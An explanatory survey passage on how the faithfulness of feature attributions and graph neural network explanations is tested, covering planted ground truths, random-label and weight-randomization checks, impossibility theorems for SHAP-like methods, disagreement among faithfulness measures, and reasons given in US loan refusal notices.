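Developers can avoid choosing between the original model and a retrained one if they prepare the model for missing features before deploying it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for RoBERTa, a language model, by modifying fine-tuning so that the model becomes familiar with masked words. Performance didn't fall on any of the 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer out of distribution. Researchers can then mask words in the deployed model's inputs without retraining it, but the method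 doesn't help with models already in use.

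## Tests with known answers and disagreement between measures

Correcting for distribution shift can make a measure more stable without making it correct. The most direct check is to build a test case whose right explanation is already known. This is common in work on graphs. Of the 19 earlier papers that Proszewska and Siddharth compare, 11 evaluate explanations against a known answer.

### When the model ignores the planted answer

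In GNNExplainer's motif datasets, a planted motif determines the labels, so an explanation counts as correct if it selects the motif. But a faithful explanation has to give the reason for the model's output, and the model may not use the motif. If it doesn't, a faithful explanation leaves the motif out and gets a bad score. Faber and colleagues raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), and *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022) summarizes it.

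The GNN may also need only part of the motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle inside the five-node house usually led to the correct prediction too, with similarly low entropy. If a GNN relies on the triangle alone, a faithful explanation recovers only three of the six edges labeled correct, fewer than an explanation that lists the whole house.

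*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a poorly trained GNN may rely on an entirely different rationale from the planted one. Some planted answers are also too easy to find, since picking random nodes or edges can recover them.

Faber and colleagues responded with three new datasets, infection, community and saturation, designed to avoid such mismatches. They tested five methods, which *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists as gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* instead proposes searching for the motif that gives each GNN the lowest entropy and using that motif as the answer. This makes the answer specific to the model, but it also makes the test a sufficiency measure, because the search looks for the subgraph from which the GNN predicts most confidently. GNNExplainer looks for much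 the same thing, so it would have an advantage.

Planted answers and faithfulness measures sometimes agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked methods by a score that combines necessity and sufficiency, then by how well they recovered known answers. The two rankings were strongly correlated on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. The agreement is reassuring for datasets where the GNN uses the motif, but it isn't evidence for which ranking to trust when they differ.

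### Models with nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no tokens were the correct explanation for a label. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, and another contained different punctuation marks in random order. The models could not learn a rule that worked on new sequences and performed at about chance level.

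With nothing to find, the token that an attribution method ranks first should be equally likely to appear at any position. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from this, on a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1. The table gives the results over ten training runs for four of their six methods:

| Method | Stops and commas, BERT | Stops and commas, ModernBERT | Mixed punctuation, BERT | Mixed punctuation, ModernBERT |
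|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The gradient for ModernBERT was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence on full stops and commas. ModernBERT generally had less position bias than BERT but a stronger bias towards particular tokens.

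Some of this bias must come from the attribution methods, because they disagree about the same network. But some may come from the network itself. Even with random labels, it still computes a score from its input, and that score may depend more on the first token than on the tenth. An attribution that favours the first token would then be faithful. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with an even spread mixes the two sources. They also found that the method that differed most from the others always had the most position bias, and cautiously suggest that unusual explanations are less reliable. However, four of the six methods use gradients, so a majority could share an error.

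Kamp and colleagues then computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores on the mixed punctuation. Every method scored between −0.07 and 0.01, so neither measure distinguished the gradient from the other methods. They conclude that the measures can't detect this bias when a model has failed to learn its task.

One would expect this if the class score barely changes with the input. Any selection is then sufficient and none is necessary, so every explanation gets 0 on both measures. The rescaled version of infidelity has the same problem. When the score never changes, its factor β becomes 0 and every attribution gets a perfect result. Without β, only an attribution of all zeros would be perfect.

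There may also be a simpler cause. The text defines both scores by the probability of the true label, and the true labels here are random. With two classes, a change that raises one label's probability lowers the other's by the same amount, so the changes cancel out on average even if individual predictions change a lot.

Kamp and colleagues also tested the models on a task they could learn, recognizing statements about causes. They put three causal sentences together in all six possible orders. Each sentence appears twice in each position, so even if one contains the strongest signal, the attributions should favour no position overall. BERT's attributions slightly favoured the last sentence. This is a better test than the random labels because there is something to explain, but BERT itself may still give more weight to what comes last.

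### Randomizing the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues popularized another check, which is to replace a model's trained weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned. Møller and colleagues used this test for Ra-NEM, and Sunger and colleagues used it for SSplain.

The test can detect explanations that ignore the model, but passing it is only weak evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, since new weights would give completely new scores.

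Failing this test can also be misleading. Suppose a method multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, and 95% of the image is black. Black pixels have a value of zero, so their score is zero whatever the weights are. The maps from the trained and random networks therefore agree on at least 95% of the pixels and outline the same bright object, even if their scores within the object are unrelated. This similarity comes from the image, and comparing only the bright pixels would reveal the difference.

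### Testing the measures

The measures used to judge explanations can themselves be tested. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reviews several attempts. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, and found that measures for image explanations don't all measure the same kind of fidelity. *Zorro* (2021) notes something similar for graphs, where an explanation can preserve the prediction well but still be unstable when the rest of the input changes.

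Chan and colleagues (2022) compared measures by how often they rank faithful explanations above random ones. This requires knowing which explanations are faithful. Suppose we declare "excellent" and "superb" the faithful pair for the invented review. Comprehensiveness then ranks this pair above both other pairs, while sufficiency ranks it above neither. If we declare "excellent" and "cheap" the faithful pair instead, sufficiency looks like the better measure.

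*GInX-Eval* (2023) uses planted answers as reference points, including the true motif, a random selection and an inverted answer, in which an edge of importance w gets 1 − w. A good measure should rank them in that order if the GNN uses the motif.

Random selections can be surprisingly hard to beat. Agarwal and colleagues tested GNN explanations on nine real datasets with the following measure, where lower is better:

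unfaithfulness = average distance between f(G′) and f(G′ with only the explanation kept)

Here f(G′) is the GNN's list of class probabilities, and the average covers the original graph and slightly altered copies of it. Random edges did about as well as the best explanation methods and sometimes better. The scores alone don't show whether the methods were poor or the measure couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

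Testing the measures on deliberately wrong explanations would help to separate these possibilities. A summary of *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* describes self-explaining GNNs that researchers manipulated to highlight irrelevant nodes. The models encoded the predicted label in the importance scores, and most kept an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of at least 92%. A measure fails this test if it rates these explanations as faithful. Passing doesn't show that a measure works, because one that rejects every explanation would also pass.

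According to Shanklin and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues recommend choosing the settings of a faithfulness measure to suit the task, and question whether faithfulness is always a sensible goal when designing a GNN.

### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Even a perfectly computed attribution can't reveal the answers to some questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine what a user can infer from an attribution about how the model responds to changes near the input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan.

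Their theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. Completeness is defined as it is for integrated gradients, except that the baseline score may be an average over several inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-black image usually does. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

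A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. If the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). One model rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Another rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both get an attribution of 1, but a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, if each continues in the same direction. We can also change the attribution to any value by changing f(0), while leaving the model the same near x = 1.

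Bilodeau and colleagues extend this construction to many features. They conclude that no test based only on a complete and linear attribution can satisfy

specificity + sensitivity > 1

where specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with one behaviour, such as rising, and sensitivity is the same for models with the other. A coin flip achieves a sum of exactly 1. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that SHAP gives useless answers for every network people train.

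They also claim that, for models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. For n = 2 and a baseline with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the attribution is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. But the printed result needs another condition on the baseline, because with a baseline fixed at 0.8, which meets the stated condition, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

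In experiments on eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at predicting whether the output would rise or whether it was sensitive to the feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

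People do read attributions this way. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a treatment's measured benefit. The theorem shows that this inference needs further assumptions.

The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. Attributions usually describe linear models correctly. The gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, although it can fail for larger ones. The theorem also doesn't cover features with only two possible values, such as a word that is present or absent. The most general alternative to attribution is to query the model. A user who wants to know what happens when income rises by 5% can run the model with that income. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise users to define the task first.

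### Three choices behind a measure

Shanklin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to faithfulness. They write a measure as

faithfulness(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to run. The assessment ℓ gives each response a value according to how well it supports the explanation. The aggregation A combines these values into one number. For "excellent" and "cheap", comprehensiveness makes a single comparison with the review "superb", assesses it as 0.9 − 0.7, and has nothing further to combine.

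They express eight measures in this form:

| Measure | Comparisons | Response that favours the explanation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | score changes by the predicted amount | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of n features replaced | larger falls for sets with higher total attribution | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | score falls | mean (one comparison) |
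| Area over the perturbation curve | top k features altered, for several k | score falls | mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | noise added to the top k, for several k | score changes in either direction | mean |
| Sufficiency | only selected features kept | score stays high | mean (one comparison) |
| Insertion | top k features restored, for several k | score is high | mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to all but the top k, for several k | score stays the same | mean |

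Even small differences between measures matter. If altering the top features raises the model's score by 0.3, this counts in favor of the explanation under the prediction gap but against it under the area over the perturbation curve. The framework leaves out ROAR and other tests that retrain the model.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings, using a single four-feature model whose score never falls when a feature is added. They consider three sources of such disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, fill in the details of a shared idea differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They favour the second explanation. A selected subset can be interpreted in more than one way. Selecting "excellent" and "cheap", for example, could mean that these words are enough for the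 prediction or that the prediction needs them, and here only the first is true.

The argument that measurement error doesn't cause the reversals is strong, because they occur even when every score is exact. The argument that rival ideas of faithfulness don't cause them is weaker, because the framework admits only measures that compare the model's outputs on different inputs. It therefore excludes the view that a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation.

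### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on adverse action notices, in which US lenders are legally required to tell applicants the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit. The official interpretation of the law requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. Regulators withdrew their guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the legal requirement remains.

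In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related columns into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest score on a version of faithfulness correlation, so choosing this method also means choosing that measure.

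The main reason for a score can depend on which reference the applicant is compared with. Suppose the risk score rises by 0.5 for every $10,000 of income below the reference and for every ten percentage points of credit utilization (the share of available credit in use) above it. An applicant earns $30,000 and uses 80% of her credit. Compared with someone who barely qualifies, at $45,000 and 40%, her income adds 0.75 and her utilization adds 2. Compared with a very strong applicant, at $100,000 and 20%, they add 3.5 and 3, so income becomes the main reason.

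Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice must explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each column.

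How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But fixing just the utilization would cut the score by 4, more than the 3 from fixing the late payments. An applicant whose utilization figure was wrong wouldn't learn from the notice that it needed checking.

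Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose score is more than 3.5 above the reference. The applicant is at 9.5. If she corrects both factors in the notice, she is still at 4 and the lender refuses her again. If she corrects late payments and utilization instead, she falls to 2.5 and gets the loan. The pair in the notice is sufficient for a refusal, since it would put the reference applicant at 5.5, but it isn't necessary. Late payments and utilization together are necessary but not sufficient, since they would put the reference applicant at only 3.

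This seems a good reason to prefer necessity when a notice is meant to help applicants improve. Shanklin and colleagues don't go that far. They point out that testing factors one at a time fails when either of two problems triggers the same penalty, because correcting one leaves the penalty in place. The two synonyms raised the same difficulty. Testing pairs of factors would solve it here, but the lender would still have to decide what to do when a refusal has more causes than fit on the notice.

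### One correct measure or several

On one view, faithfulness is a single property, measures detect it imperfectly, and better tests will eventually show which measure is best. Shanklin and colleagues think no measure is correct for every use, because an explanation has to make a definite claim before anyone can check it, and how the explanation is used determines what it claims.

The loan example supports them, since each pair of factors is a correct answer to a reasonable question. But the intended use determines only which question to ask. The model determines whether the applicant would get the loan after correcting two particular entries, and a measure can give a wrong result if it uses an unsuitable replacement or tests a retrained model. Planted answers, randomization and reliability tests help find such errors once the claim is clear.

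Choosing a measure according to how the explanation will be used is also risky when the organization providing the explanation makes the choice. A lender could compute several measures and report the one that makes its notices look most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues call for reporting the choices behind a measure and the reasons for them. This safeguard would be stronger if the lender had to commit to those choices before seeing the scores.
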